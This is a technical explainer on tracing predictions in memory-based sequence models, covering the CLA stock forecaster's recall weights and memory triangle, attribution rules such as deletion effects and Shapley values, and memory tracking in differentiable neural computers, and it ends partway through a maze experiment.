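# Tracing Predictions to Stored Memories in Retrieval-Augmented Sequence Learners

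## What does it mean to trace a prediction to a stored memory?

A retrieval-augmented sequence learner processes data in order and retrieves some of its stored past material at each step. Forecasters, language models and software agents can all work this way. Because the stored material stays in separate pieces, an observer can log which pieces the system retrieved, when, and with what weight. Tracing a prediction means using that log to find the pieces retrieved for it. Designers often present such systems as more transparent than neural networks that blend everything they have processed into one internal state.

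In *Making Good on LSTMs' Unfulfilled Promise*, Philps, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2019) tested a stock-picking forecaster in simulation on emerging-market shares between 2006 and 2017. The system stored a memory in January 2007, during market turbulence, and recalled it in the financial crisis and its aftermath, from September 2008 to December 2010. The authors conclude that such a system can explain "which memory did what and when". A log can establish which memory was recalled and when, but it is much harder to establish what influence that memory had.

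A memory is one separately addressable entry in the store, and the store is all the memories the system can read. The base learner is the part of the system that could predict without the store. Each memory has a write time, the step at which the system stored it, and may have many recall times, the steps at which the system reads it. The recall trace is the record of those reads, including the recall weight each memory received.

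### Writing, reading and predicting

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models*, a survey of the field, describe these systems with three equations:

$$\mathcal{M}_t = W_\phi(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}, o_t, Q)$$

$$r_t = R_\psi(\mathcal{M}_t, o_t, Q)$$

$$\hat{y}_t = P_\theta(o_t, r_t, Q)$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps. The observation $o_t$ is what the system observes directly at step $t$, such as the last 90 days of electricity demand. $Q$ is an optional description of the task, such as a user's typed question. The write operation $W$ takes the old store $\mathcal{M}_{t-1}$ and the new observation and returns the updated store $\mathcal{M}_t$. The read operation $R$ returns the recalled material $r_t$ from that store. The prediction operation $P$ combines $r_t$ with $o_t$ to produce the output $\hat{y}_t$, where the hat marks an estimate. The Greek subscripts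 stand for the adjustable numbers inside each operation, which training usually sets.

Electricity demand also shows why a memory store helps. A forecaster limited to a 90-day window that ends in autumn lacks the most useful precedent, the previous winter's peak.

The read operation produces the recall trace before $P$ makes the prediction. $P$ receives both the recalled material and the current observation, but the equations don't require it to give the recalled material much weight, or any. Most problems with memory traces stem from this gap between $r_t$ and $\hat{y}_t$.

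A system need not write to memory at every step. *Retrieval-Enhanced Machine Learning* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework covering language, vision and time series in which a system must form a query, retrieve something and use the result, but storing new material is optional. Many forecasters search a fixed archive, where the memories may all share one write time and the date of the recorded event is more informative. That date is part of a memory's provenance, the recorded path back to the events or documents behind it. Dates also matter for accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues point out that any outcome a forecaster retrieves must have happened by the time of the query, because otherwise the system is copying from the future.

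### Why a hidden state is harder to trace

The same three equations also describe networks with no separate memories at all. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from the 1990s, carries its past forward in a cell state. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, write the update as

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the cell state and $z_t$ is the new input to the cell. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to add. If the old state is 0.8, the forget gate $f_t$ is 0.5 and the gated input $i_t z_t$ is 0.2, the new state is 0.6. An old state of 0.4 with the same forget gate and a gated input of 0.4 also gives 0.6, so we can't tell from the new state alone which history produced it.

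Someone who had kept every input and gate value could unroll the sum and attach a term to each past step, but the terms would not be independent. The gates and cell inputs at each step depend on the network's previous output, and therefore on everything before it. An addressable store avoids this particular problem because its entry from January 2007 is still separate in 2008, and an engineer can open, date or remove it.

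### Keys, values and recall weights

To find the right entry, most such systems split each memory into a key, which the system matches on, and a value, which it gets back. The system compares the keys with a query, which describes the present. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares keys and values to the index and text of a book. The index is good for finding a subject, but only the text has the content.

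Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, built a forecaster that follows this pattern closely. Each key is a past window of the series, and its value is the stretch that followed. The current window is the query. The system subtracts the last reading from each window, so that it compares shapes and not levels, and computes the correlation $\rho_i$ between the query and every key. It keeps the $k$ best matches, which is top-$k$ recall, and converts their similarities into recall weights with a softmax function:

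$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\rho_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j \in J} \exp(\rho_j/\tau)}$$

$J$ is the set of the $k$ best matches. Memories outside $J$ get a weight of zero, and the weights inside it are positive and add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the best match, and Han and colleagues set it to 0.1. The recalled material is the weighted sum of the values, $r_t = \sum_i w_i v_i$.

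An invented example with three stored memories shows the arithmetic. Each memory's value is the percentage change in demand that followed a past week. The temperature is 0.1, and the system recalls the top two memories.

| Memory | Similarity to the present | Value | Recall weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −3 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.8 | +1 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.5 | +9 | 0 |

The weighted sum is −1.92, so the forecast is a fall of just under 2 per cent. The weights look decisive partly because of the temperature and top-two limit the designer chose. With a temperature of 1 and no top-two limit, the same three similarities would give weights of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, and the prediction would appear to draw on the whole store.

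A system can use keys and values without being traceable. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) compares two designs. Softmax attention, the read operation in the transformer networks behind most language models, keeps every key-value pair and computes fresh weights for each query. Linear attention adds the pairs into one matrix of fixed size, $\mathbf{M}_t = \mathbf{M}_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$, and multiplies the query by it. The result is still algebraically a sum over past pairs, so anyone who had saved the pairs elsewhere could compute each one's term, but the matrix alone has no separate entries to date or delete. Designers accept this loss because linear attention's computing time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while softmax attention's grows in proportion to the square of the length.

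### What a memory may hold

What a trace is worth to a reader depends a good deal on the contents of the memories. Four kinds are common:

- **A past example.** Han and colleagues' forecaster returns a stretch of real history, which an analyst can plot next to the present.
- **A hidden state.** Some networks store vectors that they computed themselves at an earlier step. The vector means little to a person without a link back to the input that produced it.
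- **A trained model.** The stock-picking forecaster stores copies of its own earlier versions. Recall then means running an old model on today's data, which yields a new forecast and not a record of an old outcome.
- **A piece of text.** Agents often store notes from earlier tasks, and question-answering systems store documents. Anyone can read these, though a note may be a summary that leaves out the events behind it.

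Provenance can fail for any kind of stored memory. Nguyen and colleagues describe stores of learned prototypes, where training condenses many past cases into a few representative entries. The system can report exactly which prototype it read, but the prototype has no date because it doesn't record an actual event. Similarly, an agent that condenses its experience into written notes of general lessons may turn a coincidence into a rule.

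### Access, contribution, deletion and understanding

Nguyen and colleagues write that external memory provides an audit trail by identifying "the exact past episodes or prototypes that triggered an output". The word "triggered" combines several questions that each need different evidence.

**Which memories did the system read?** This is a question about access, and a log made at the moment of reading can answer it. The log must show what actually reached the model. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, studied coding agents, which are language models that use tools to work on software tasks, and recorded whether each memory arrived whole or was cut short by a length limit. Their results also show that an agent can receive a memory without using it. Across 8,000 runs with three memory systems, 71.5 to 98.6 per cent of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant to the task,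 depending on the system. Of the relevant entries, the agents left 51.3 to 79.7 per cent unused, meaning that they did not act on them, look them up in fuller form or mention them.

A language model made these judgements by following each agent's later steps, so they concern visible use of the memory. Xu and colleagues state that the judgements do not measure what would have happened without it. Still, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle their memories, reports a similar general finding. In three memory systems, 61 to 62 per cent of the errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

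A memory's **contribution** is its share of the output, calculated under a stated rule. In the three-memory example, the natural rule is weight times value, which assigns −2.19 to A, +0.27 to B and nothing to C. These add up to the forecast of −1.92 only because the example uses the weighted sum as its forecast. Han and colleagues' system passes the recalled stretch and the current window through further learned layers, so its recall weights divide up $r_t$ but do not directly divide up $\hat{y}_t$.

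Other rules are possible, such as the Shapley value, which averages a memory's marginal effect over every order in which the memories could be added. A contribution is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which rule produced it. Contribution also differs from popularity. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) separates how often an agent retrieves a memory from how much the memory contributes when retrieved.

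**What would change without the memory?** The deletion effect measures this by removing the memory and running the prediction again. Without A, memory C moves into the top two, the weights shift, and the forecast goes from −1.92 to +1.38, a change of 3.30, which is 1.5 times A's contribution. Without B, the forecast drops by 0.86, about three times B's contribution. Removing C changes nothing, even though C would enter the forecast if either A or B were missing. The two measures can differ without either being wrong, because contribution describes the original run, while the deletion effect compares that run with one that lacks the memory.

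Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) apply the same test to text in *ContextCite*. If a passage led a language model to a statement, removing the passage should substantially change the probability of that statement. They distinguish this from asking which passages support the statement. When a model misreads a source and asserts something false, no passage may support the assertion, but the removal test can still find the misread passage.

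Testing memories by removing them one at a time takes an extra run for each, and a zero result can mislead. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that knowledge in a model's weights can mask the effect of a passage. If the base learner would have given the same answer without the passage, deleting it changes little, however relevant it was. For systems already in use, *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) proposes randomising which memories reach the model in a fraction of interactions, which may make some of those responses worse.

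**Does a person understand the result?** Only a study with people can answer this. Participants might use a trace to predict the system's next output or to spot a bad one. Such a study would not replace logs, formulas and reruns, because people can be satisfied by an explanation that isn't faithful, meaning it doesn't match what produced the output. Even a faithful trace can be hard to understand if it consists of several hundred vectors. For the stock-picking forecaster, Philps and colleagues chart the recalled memories and interpret the chart, but they report no test of whether an investor could use it.

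## How does a forecaster that stores its past models show which one it used?

The forecaster that recalled a January 2007 memory during the financial crisis uses a method called Continual Learning Augmentation (CLA). *Continual Learning Augmented Investment Decisions* (Philps, Garcez and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLA, and the 2019 paper extended it to more kinds of learner and more ways of measuring similarity. The fullest account is Philps's doctoral thesis, *A Temporal Continual Learning Framework for Investment Decisions* (2020).

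CLA addresses catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned from old data when it trains on new data. A network that retrains on this year's market may no longer forecast well if last year's conditions return. CLA therefore keeps copies of old networks and runs them on today's data.

This makes CLA unusually easy to trace, at least as far as the forecast. CLA recalls a set of forecasts, and the prediction step only averages them, with no further learned layers in between. Its memory is also slightly odd. Nguyen and colleagues don't count fixed, trained parameters as memory, because they hold general regularities rather than particular past events. CLA stores whole sets of such parameters, each with a date and an address, but it still recalls a set of regularities.

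### Storing a model when it stops working

The base learner in the 2019 test was either an LSTM or a small feed-forward network, which carries no state from one step to the next. Its input was a table with one row per stock and columns of factor loadings, which estimate how strongly a stock's returns have moved with the whole market and with "value" (cheaply priced) stocks. From this table, the base learner forecast each stock's total return in US dollars over the next 12 months. The feed-forward network trained on just the latest four quarters, so it could use older information only if the store had kept a copy.

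At each step, the system does the following:

1. It compares the base learner's earlier forecast with the actual outcome and takes the absolute error, $|\hat{y}_t - y_t|$.
2. If the error reaches a threshold, $J_{crit}$, the remember-gate copies the base learner into the store as a new memory.
3. It retrains the base learner on current data, overwriting the old parameters.
4. The recall-gate runs the base learner and every memory on the current data and mixes their forecasts.

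Each memory is a key-value pair, $(\tilde{X}_m, \theta_m)$. The key $\tilde{X}_m$ is the context, which is the data that trained the copied model or a compressed representation of that data. The value $\theta_m$ is the copied model's parameters.

The order of the second and third steps affects what a write time means. The gate copies the outgoing model, which has just made a large error, so a memory from January 2007 holds a model that was trained on earlier data and had stopped working by then. A reader of the trace could easily assume that the memory holds what was learned from that month's turbulence. Scoring adds a further lag, because a 12-month forecast can't be fully scored until 12 months have passed, although the papers' equations treat the outcome as one step ahead.

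The moment of failure may not be the best time to save a model. Philps reports that in later tests on single series, saving the parameters when the error fell below a critical level worked better than saving them when it rose above one. He leaves this for future work, and also lists a gate for forgetting memories as a possible addition. The papers mention forgetting, but their printed algorithm only adds to the store.

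### Learning the threshold

The argument for using errors as a trigger is that a model that fits current conditions should have errors close to zero, with no pattern. A spike suggests that the relation between the inputs and the returns has changed. It could also be noise, so the system needs a way to decide how large a spike must be to count as a trigger.

CLA chooses the threshold again at every step. It takes the smallest and largest absolute errors so far, spaces 20 candidate values evenly between them, and picks the best:

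$$J_{crit} = \underset{j \,\in\, \text{grid}}{\arg\min}\; f(X_t, j)$$

Here $f(X_t, j)$ is the forecasting error that CLA would have had up to time $t$ with threshold $j$. CLA stores fewer models when the threshold is higher. Philps and colleagues expect noisier data to produce fewer memories, partly because noise raises the learned threshold. In one run that Philps charts, the threshold fluctuated at first and stabilized within about 18 months.

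A single threshold is much simpler than the learned controllers in some other memory systems, and Philps defends it by arguing that there is too little data to train a complex model. About 3,000 emerging-market stocks with five years of history give about 15,000 training examples. Under a common rule of thumb of ten examples per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 1,500 parameters. The differentiable neural computer, a well-known network with a learned external memory, has about 891,000.

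The simplicity also helps with tracing, because anyone can check why the system stored a memory by comparing the error with the threshold at that step. The log has to include both values because the threshold changes, so an error that triggers a write in one year might not in another.

### Comparing the present with each memory's past

The recall-gate calculates a distance $D_m$ between the current inputs and the context of each memory. Philps and colleagues tested four ways of calculating this distance.

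Euclidean distance compares two series point by point. The series 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0 have the same bump one step apart, and their Euclidean distance is √2, or about 1.41. Dynamic time warping (DTW) can stretch or compress the time axis before it compares the points, and it gives these two series a distance of 0. CLA limits how far DTW can stretch the axis.

With either measure, each memory has to keep its raw training data. Comparing every past stock with every present one would be slow, so the system draws random pairs and averages their distances:

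$$\hat{D}(\tilde{X}_m, X_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d\big(\tilde{X}_{m,r_1},\, X_{t,r_2}\big)$$

The function $d$ is Euclidean distance or DTW, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are row numbers drawn at random for each of the $N$ pairs. This sampling adds noise to the recall weights, so two runs with the same memories and data can weight those memories differently. To reproduce a weight, an auditor needs the random draws as well as the data.

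The third measure uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. Each memory has an autoencoder trained on its past data. The system passes today's data through it and measures how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. A large difference means that today's data is unlike that memory's past data. The fourth measure, warp-AE, does the same but uses DTW to compare the two versions.

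Philps puts the context at about 240 kilobytes per memory with raw data and 3.2 kilobytes with an autoencoder, but the autoencoder makes a recall harder to understand. With raw data, an analyst can open the memory and look at the old factor loadings that resembled today's. An autoencoder leaves only a reconstruction error and some network weights. In Enterprising Investor's *Continual Learning* (2019), an article for investment professionals, Philps describes CLA's memories as "human readable (not black boxes)". That description fits the dates and a context stored as raw data, but not the network parameters that make the forecast.

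In tests on artificial data, how well these distances picked out useful memories depended on the data's structure. When Philps hid distorted sine waves among random numbers, both autoencoder measures did badly at telling them apart. He then built tables of 500 time steps with 500 values at each step, which are more like stock data, and skewed them by increasing amounts. All four distances grew as the skew across each step increased, but only the autoencoder measures also grew with the skew over time.

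In the stock simulations, more distant (less similar) memories tended to make larger forecasting errors. Across memories at a given step, the correlation between distance and error was positive 70 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the measure. For individual memories followed over time, it was positive in 65 to 100 per cent of cases. These figures reflect only the sign of each correlation, so the relationship could still be weak.

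### Splitting one forecast between the models

The recall-gate turns the distances into weights and adds up the weighted forecasts:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi(X_t, \theta_m)\left[1 - \frac{D_m}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} D_j}\right]$$

The term $\phi(X_t, \theta_m)$ is the forecast that model $m$ makes from today's data. In the papers, the mixture includes the base learner, so $M$ must be the number of memories plus one.

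The bracket is the weight. A closer model gets a larger one, as it should, but the weights don't add up to 1. Summing the bracket over all the models gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[1 - \frac{D_m}{\sum_j D_j}\right] = M - 1$$

because the ones add up to $M$ and the fractions add up to 1. With three models the weights total 2, and the formula returns twice the weighted average. To read the weights as shares of a forecast, we have to divide them by $M-1$:

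$$s_m = \frac{1}{M-1}\left[1 - \frac{D_m}{\sum_j D_j}\right]$$

Both papers and the thesis print the formula without this division. The formula also fails before the first write, when the base learner is the only model. Its weight would be 1 − 1 = 0, so its forecast has to be used unweighted.

An invented example shows the split for one stock, with a base learner and two memories.

| Model | Distance | Weight as printed | Share | Forecast | Contribution (points) |
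|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base learner | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 4% | 1.33 |
| Memory 1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.417 | 10% | 4.17 |
| Memory 2 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −2% | −0.50 |
| Total | 6 | 2.000 | 1.000 | | 5.00 |

The forecast is 5.0 per cent, and Memory 1 supplies most of it. The formula as printed would give 10 per cent.

Leaving out the division multiplies every stock's forecast by the same number, because the shares depend on the step and the model but not on the stock. The ranking of the stocks stays the same, and CLA trades on that ranking, so the effect on the investment results is limited. However, the forecasts would be the wrong size, and the learned threshold might also be wrong because it depends on CLA's forecasting error.

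The shares also depend only on the relative sizes of the distances. Distances of 200, 100 and 300 would give the same shares as 2, 1 and 3, even though no stored model would then closely resemble the present. A trace that records only shares can't show whether the closest model is a good match or just the least poor one, so it should record the raw distances too. The formula also limits how large any one share can be. With three models the limit is one half, which matters when judging how few memories a prediction really depends on.

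### Reading the memory triangle

Philps and colleagues display the recall trace as a chart that they later called a memory triangle. Time runs from left to right, and each row represents a memory that the system could have stored. The system could store one at every step, so the chart gains a row each time and forms a triangle. The top row is the base learner. At each date the chart highlights the row with the highest weight.

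The row highlighted at a given date marks the model with the most weight. Each memory's row begins at the time that memory was written. If the top row is highlighted, the base learner had more weight than any memory.

The chart in the 2018 paper contains four memories. One from July 2006 has the highest weight from September 2007 to October 2008, and one from December 2009 has the highest weight from 2011 to mid-2014 and again in late 2016. In the 2019 chart, the January 2007 memory appears from 2008 to 2010 and again in 2013 and 2015–16. Philps and colleagues match these periods to market crises and government stimulus, but that interpretation needs separate evidence.

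The triangle is easy to read because it leaves out most of the trace. It shows which model had the most weight but not by how much. In the worked example, the chart would highlight Memory 1 and omit the 58 per cent of the weight on the other two models. A model that led by 0.34 to 0.33 would look the same as one that led by a wide margin.

Each published chart also shows a single simulation run. CLA's networks start from random weights, and two of its distance measures use random samples, so another run could store different models at different dates. Philps reasonably says that showing every run's memory events succinctly would be hard, but a count would have been enough, and neither paper reports how many runs stored a memory in or near January 2007. Without that number, we can't tell whether the memory reflects something stable in the data or an accident of one run.

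### The 2019 test

Philps and colleagues presented their results in December 2019 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The simulation covered up to 5,500 emerging-market stocks in 26 countries between 2006 and 2017. Every six months, it bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, betting that their prices would fall. All positions were the same size.

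The table gives annual returns, each the median of five runs. The relative return compares CLA with its base learner alone. The p-value is the probability of a relative return at least this far from zero if CLA made no difference.

| Base learner | Distance measure | Total return | Relative return | p-value of relative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Euclidean | 0.57% | 0.75% | 37.76% |
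| Feed-forward | DTW | 2.34% | 3.18% | 0.78% |
| Feed-forward | Autoencoder | 3.59% | 3.23% | 3.81% |
| Feed-forward | warp-AE | 2.07% | 4.01% | 0.56% |
| LSTM | Euclidean | −2.86% | 0.62% | 62.10% |
| LSTM | DTW | −1.75% | 4.07% | 0.17% |
| LSTM | Autoencoder | −0.55% | 4.65% | 0.02% |
| LSTM | warp-AE | 0.87% | 5.87% | under 0.01% |

CLA beat its base learner in all eight comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in six of them. But the base learners performed poorly. The LSTM alone lost about 3.5 to 5.8 per cent a year, and the feed-forward network roughly broke even or lost up to 2 per cent. These figures come from subtracting the relative return from the total return, as the paper suggests. Philps estimates that adding CLA to a feed-forward base learner that earned more than about 2 per cent a year would on average have made the results worse.

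The absolute results were poor. None of the positive Sharpe ratios (return divided by volatility) differed significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. The best was 0.50, for the feed-forward network with an autoencoder, with a p-value of 8.58 per cent. Philps and colleagues also left trading costs out of the simulation, explaining that they wanted to measure relative performance. But costs could affect that too if CLA traded more than its base learner, and the paper doesn't report how much either traded.

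CLA had done better in an earlier test. In 2018, Philps and colleagues ran simulations on up to 4,500 stocks from developed and emerging markets, covering 2003 to 2017. Over 50 runs, CLA with similarity weights had a median return of 7.18 per cent a year, 4.24 per cent more than its base learner, and its Sharpe ratio was significant.

The thesis repeats the 2019 results with some unexplained differences. For the feed-forward network, the autoencoder and warp-AE rows are swapped, so it is unclear which measure did better. Two of the six relative returns that were significant in 2019 have p-values above 5 per cent in the thesis. The thesis also gives the worst and best of the five runs. The 2019 triangle chart comes from a single feed-forward run with an autoencoder, but returns for that set-up varied widely between runs, by at least nine percentage points a year, whichever row is correct.

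These results are dated, since the simulated data end in 2017 and the base learners were small even then. Philps describes a feed-forward network with one hidden layer of ten units. The results are some evidence that stored models helped weak forecasters in one kind of market. They have little bearing on whether the trace is a good explanation, because a system can make money even when its trace is misleading.

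### Why forecast contributions don't add up to profit

The upper half of the 2019 chart shows investment returns, coloured by memory, and Philps and colleagues write that the January 2007 memory "adds materially to the strategy return". That claim is about profit, but the worked example splits a forecast, and the split doesn't carry over to profit because of how CLA picks stocks.

The simulation buys only the stocks whose forecasts are in the top tenth. A small change in a forecast usually doesn't affect which stocks it buys, but near the cut-off it can add or remove a whole position. The cut-off depends on the forecasts for all the other stocks. For example, if a memory raises every forecast by 3 points, it has no effect on any trade because the ranking stays the same.

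A smaller version of the rule, with only two stocks, illustrates the problem. P is the stock in the worked example. For the other stock, Q, the base learner, Memory 1 and Memory 2 forecast returns of 6, 5 and 3 per cent, which the same shares combine into a forecast of 4.83 per cent. The system buys the stock with the higher combined forecast, so it buys P, whose forecast is 5.00 per cent. P then returns 8 per cent and Q returns 2 per cent.

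How much of the 8 per cent did each model earn? There are several reasonable ways to answer:

| Rule for giving credit (points) | Base learner | Memory 1 | Memory 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to forecast contributions | 2.13 | 6.67 | −0.80 | 8.00 |
| All to the highest recall weight | 0 | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Deletion effect | 0 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 8.00 |

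The first rule scales the forecast split so that it adds up to the profit. It gives the base learner 2.13 points, although the system would have bought P without the base learner. It also assigns a loss to Memory 2, although removing Memory 2 would have changed nothing.

The published chart uses the second rule. According to its caption in the thesis, it attributes returns to the highest-weighted recalled memory. A memory with 42 per cent of the weight can therefore be credited with the whole return, as Memory 1 is here. Each coloured area shows how much the strategy earned while a given memory had the highest weight, which is useful but doesn't measure how much of the return came from that memory.

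To measure a model's deletion effect, we remove the model, recalculate the shares and trade again. Only removing Memory 1 makes the system switch from P to Q, which lowers its return by 6 percentage points. The effects add up to 6 points rather than 8 because the system would still have bought Q and made 2 per cent without Memory 1.

The Shapley values do add up to the profit, if we assume that a system with no models makes no trades and earns nothing. Memory 2 now gets a small positive credit, because on its own it would have bought Q and made money. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) applies the same idea to investment portfolios. The calculation looks feasible for CLA. The 2018 run had four memories and a base learner, which makes 31 combinations, so one could simulate them all with the stored models held fixed. Neither CLA paper reports doing this.

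*From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) treats the step from holdings to performance as a separate problem. It starts with each input feature's contribution to the size of each holding, then follows those contributions through trading volume and daily returns to the Sharpe ratio, before and after costs. It uses first-order approximations, which estimate the effect of small changes, and compares them with Shapley values calculated directly on the final measure. This wouldn't by itself repair CLA's trace, because the method begins with the holdings and the trace breaks one step earlier, where forecasts become holdings. A first-order approximation wouldn't help there, because a small change in a forecast either leaves a position unchanged or switches it completely. A rule that made each holding proportional to its forecast would be much easier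 to trace.

### Retrieving one model instead of a mixture

Later work still stores forecasters but recalls them differently. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of forecasters, each with a label based on the mean and standard deviation of the data it has handled. For each new window of data, the system uses only the forecaster with the nearest label. If the window's mean is more than three standard deviations from the mean in that label, the system copies that forecaster and trains the copy on the new conditions. It deletes forecasters that stay idle for too long.

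The paper tests the pool with seven kinds of forecaster on eight datasets, including electricity use, weather and exchange rates. The pool reduced the error in 47 of the 56 combinations, by 3.5 per cent on average and by 23.9 per cent in the best case. It made no difference on road traffic data, which the paper attributes to a lack of distinct, recurring conditions.

The trace identifies exactly which forecaster made a prediction, but not what that forecaster contained at the time. Each prediction comes from one forecaster with a weight of 1, so it is simpler to trace than a CLA prediction, which mixes several models and requires calculating each one's share. CLA's developers tried using only the closest model in 2018, but preferred the mixture. Unlike CLA's frozen memories, however, these forecasters go on learning, because the system normally updates each one it retrieves with the new outcome.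 A forecaster created in January and used in March and July has been shaped by all three periods, and by the history of the forecaster it was copied from. To find out what it contained in March, an engineer would need a copy saved in March.

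## How are reads traced when the memories are a network's own internal states?

A person cannot read a stored hidden state, or run it to see what it predicts, as they could with a stored forecaster. Tracing these memories therefore requires two logs. One records which memories the network read, and the other records which input the network was processing when it wrote each of them.

The best-known network that stores its own internal states as memories is the differentiable neural computer (DNC), which DeepMind researchers introduced in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016). It learned to answer questions about family trees and routes on the London Underground. Wayne and Graves (2016) report in *Differentiable neural computers* that they could analyse how it used its memory by plotting which locations it read for each answer.

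### A controller and a matrix of slots

A DNC consists of a controller, usually an LSTM, and a matrix. Each row of the matrix is a slot that can hold one memory. At each step the controller processes one piece of input, such as a word. Its new hidden state determines what the network writes, where it writes it and what it looks for when it reads. Writing changes slot $j$ as follows:

$$M_t[j] = M_{t-1}[j]\circ\big(1 - w_t[j]\,e_t\big) + w_t[j]\,v_t$$

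The vector $v_t$ is the new material, $e_t$ is an erase vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The write weight $w_t[j]$ sets how strongly the write affects slot $j$. With a write weight of 1 and an erase vector of ones, the new material replaces the old memory. A smaller write weight leaves a blend of the two.

To read, the network computes the cosine similarity between a query and every slot, turns the similarities into recall weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted sum of the slots. There are no separate keys, so the network compares the query with the same vectors that it sums. Several read heads can do this at once, each with its own query.

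*Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control* (2019) points out that the network reads from and writes to every slot at every step. Most of the weights are tiny, but a log of which slots the network read still requires someone to choose a cut-off.

The output has two parts, which Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, write as

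$$y_t = W_h h_t + W_\mu \mu_t + b$$

Here $\mu_t$ is what the read heads returned, and $h_t$ is the controller's own output, which bypasses the memory. The matrices $W_h$ and $W_\mu$ and the constant $b$ are learned in training. The controller is therefore a base learner that could make predictions without the memory.

### Keeping one step in each slot

*Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2020) simplifies the DNC so that each slot normally holds the state from one step. Its most important change is to stop the network from updating old memories. The original DNC can write again to a slot with similar content. In a story with several facts about the same person, one slot could therefore hold several of them, and a read from that slot could not be traced to a single sentence.

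In the simplified version, the choice of slot depends only on how much the network has already written to each one:

$$a_t[\varphi(j)] = \big(1-u_t[\varphi(j)]\big)\prod_{i<j} u_t[\varphi(i)]$$

The list $\varphi$ orders the slots from least to most used, and $u_t$ is each slot's usage. If the first slot on the list is empty, its usage is 0 and its allocation $a_t$ is 1. That zero is a factor in every other slot's allocation, so those allocations are all 0 and the whole write goes to the empty slot. The network starts reusing slots only when the matrix is full. It then overwrites the earliest memories first, according to La Rosa's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024).

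La Rosa and colleagues also removed the feedback loop that, in the original DNC, gives the controller the vectors it read at the previous step along with the new input. With this loop, a new memory would reflect both the current word and what the network had just read, but the write log would record only the word. The loop would also tend to make consecutive reads return the same slots, as La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021) explain in *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*.

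The simplified version also lacks temporal links, the table of write order that lets the original DNC step forwards or backwards through its memories. La Rosa and colleagues removed the links mainly because they slowed training, and state that doing so does not affect the explanation module. The removal seems to matter little for question answering, since Franke and colleagues found that the DNC hardly used the links when answering.

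Even when each slot stores a single step, its contents don't come from just one word. The slot written at the twelfth word also contains information from the previous eleven, because the LSTM's state depends on them. La Rosa and colleagues therefore rank whole sentences. In the thesis, La Rosa reports that scores for single inputs are less reliable and can be highest for later steps, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence.

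The method doesn't work on a plain LSTM, which merges past inputs into one cell state and never looks up earlier hidden states. An engineer could save all the hidden states separately and find the ones most similar to the final state, but they would have no clear connection to the prediction because the LSTM doesn't make that comparison itself.

### Counting the reads

The explanation module works in three steps:

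1. For each input step $t$, it logs the slots whose write weight is above the average. This is usually one slot or a few.
2. During the prediction, it logs the $N_c$ slots with the highest recall weights for each read head at each step.
3. It matches the two logs and counts how many of the logged reads went to slots written during each sentence.

In notation adapted from the thesis, the score of a stretch of input $S$ is

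$$a(S) = \sum_{f \in F}\;\sum_{t \in S}\;\sum_{i=1}^{R}\big|\,\mathcal{W}_t \cap \mathcal{R}_{f,i}\,\big|$$

$\mathcal{W}_t$ is the set of slots written at step $t$, and $\mathcal{R}_{f,i}$ is the set of slots logged for read head $i$ at prediction step $f$. $F$ is the set of prediction steps, and $R$ is the number of read heads. The bars denote the number of slots in both sets.

Once a slot ranks among the top $N_c$, the score ignores the size of its recall weight. Suppose sentence A occupies one slot, which gets a recall weight of 0.6 at each of three prediction steps, and sentence B occupies three slots, which each get 0.1 at each step. If $N_c$ is 1, A scores 3 and B scores 0. If $N_c$ is 4, A still scores 3 but B scores 9, although A has twice as much total weight. The score also favors longer sentences, since they fill more slots.

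### A maze with a known answer

La Rosa and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew the right explanation. In their version of the T-maze, an agent moves along a 25-step corridor and must turn north or south at the end. It observes a symbol at every step, but only one gives the correct direction, and a number at the start indicates the step where that symbol appears. A correct turn earns a reward of 4 and a wrong one earns −0.1.

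At the junction, they checked whether one of the two most-read slots held the relevant step. They allowed two because the agent might read the memory of the starting position just as often. Over ten training runs, the match rate rose with the agent's reward, and they reported that it was at least 60 per cent even in the worst cases. Two slots picked at random from 25 would include the right one only 8 per cent of the time.

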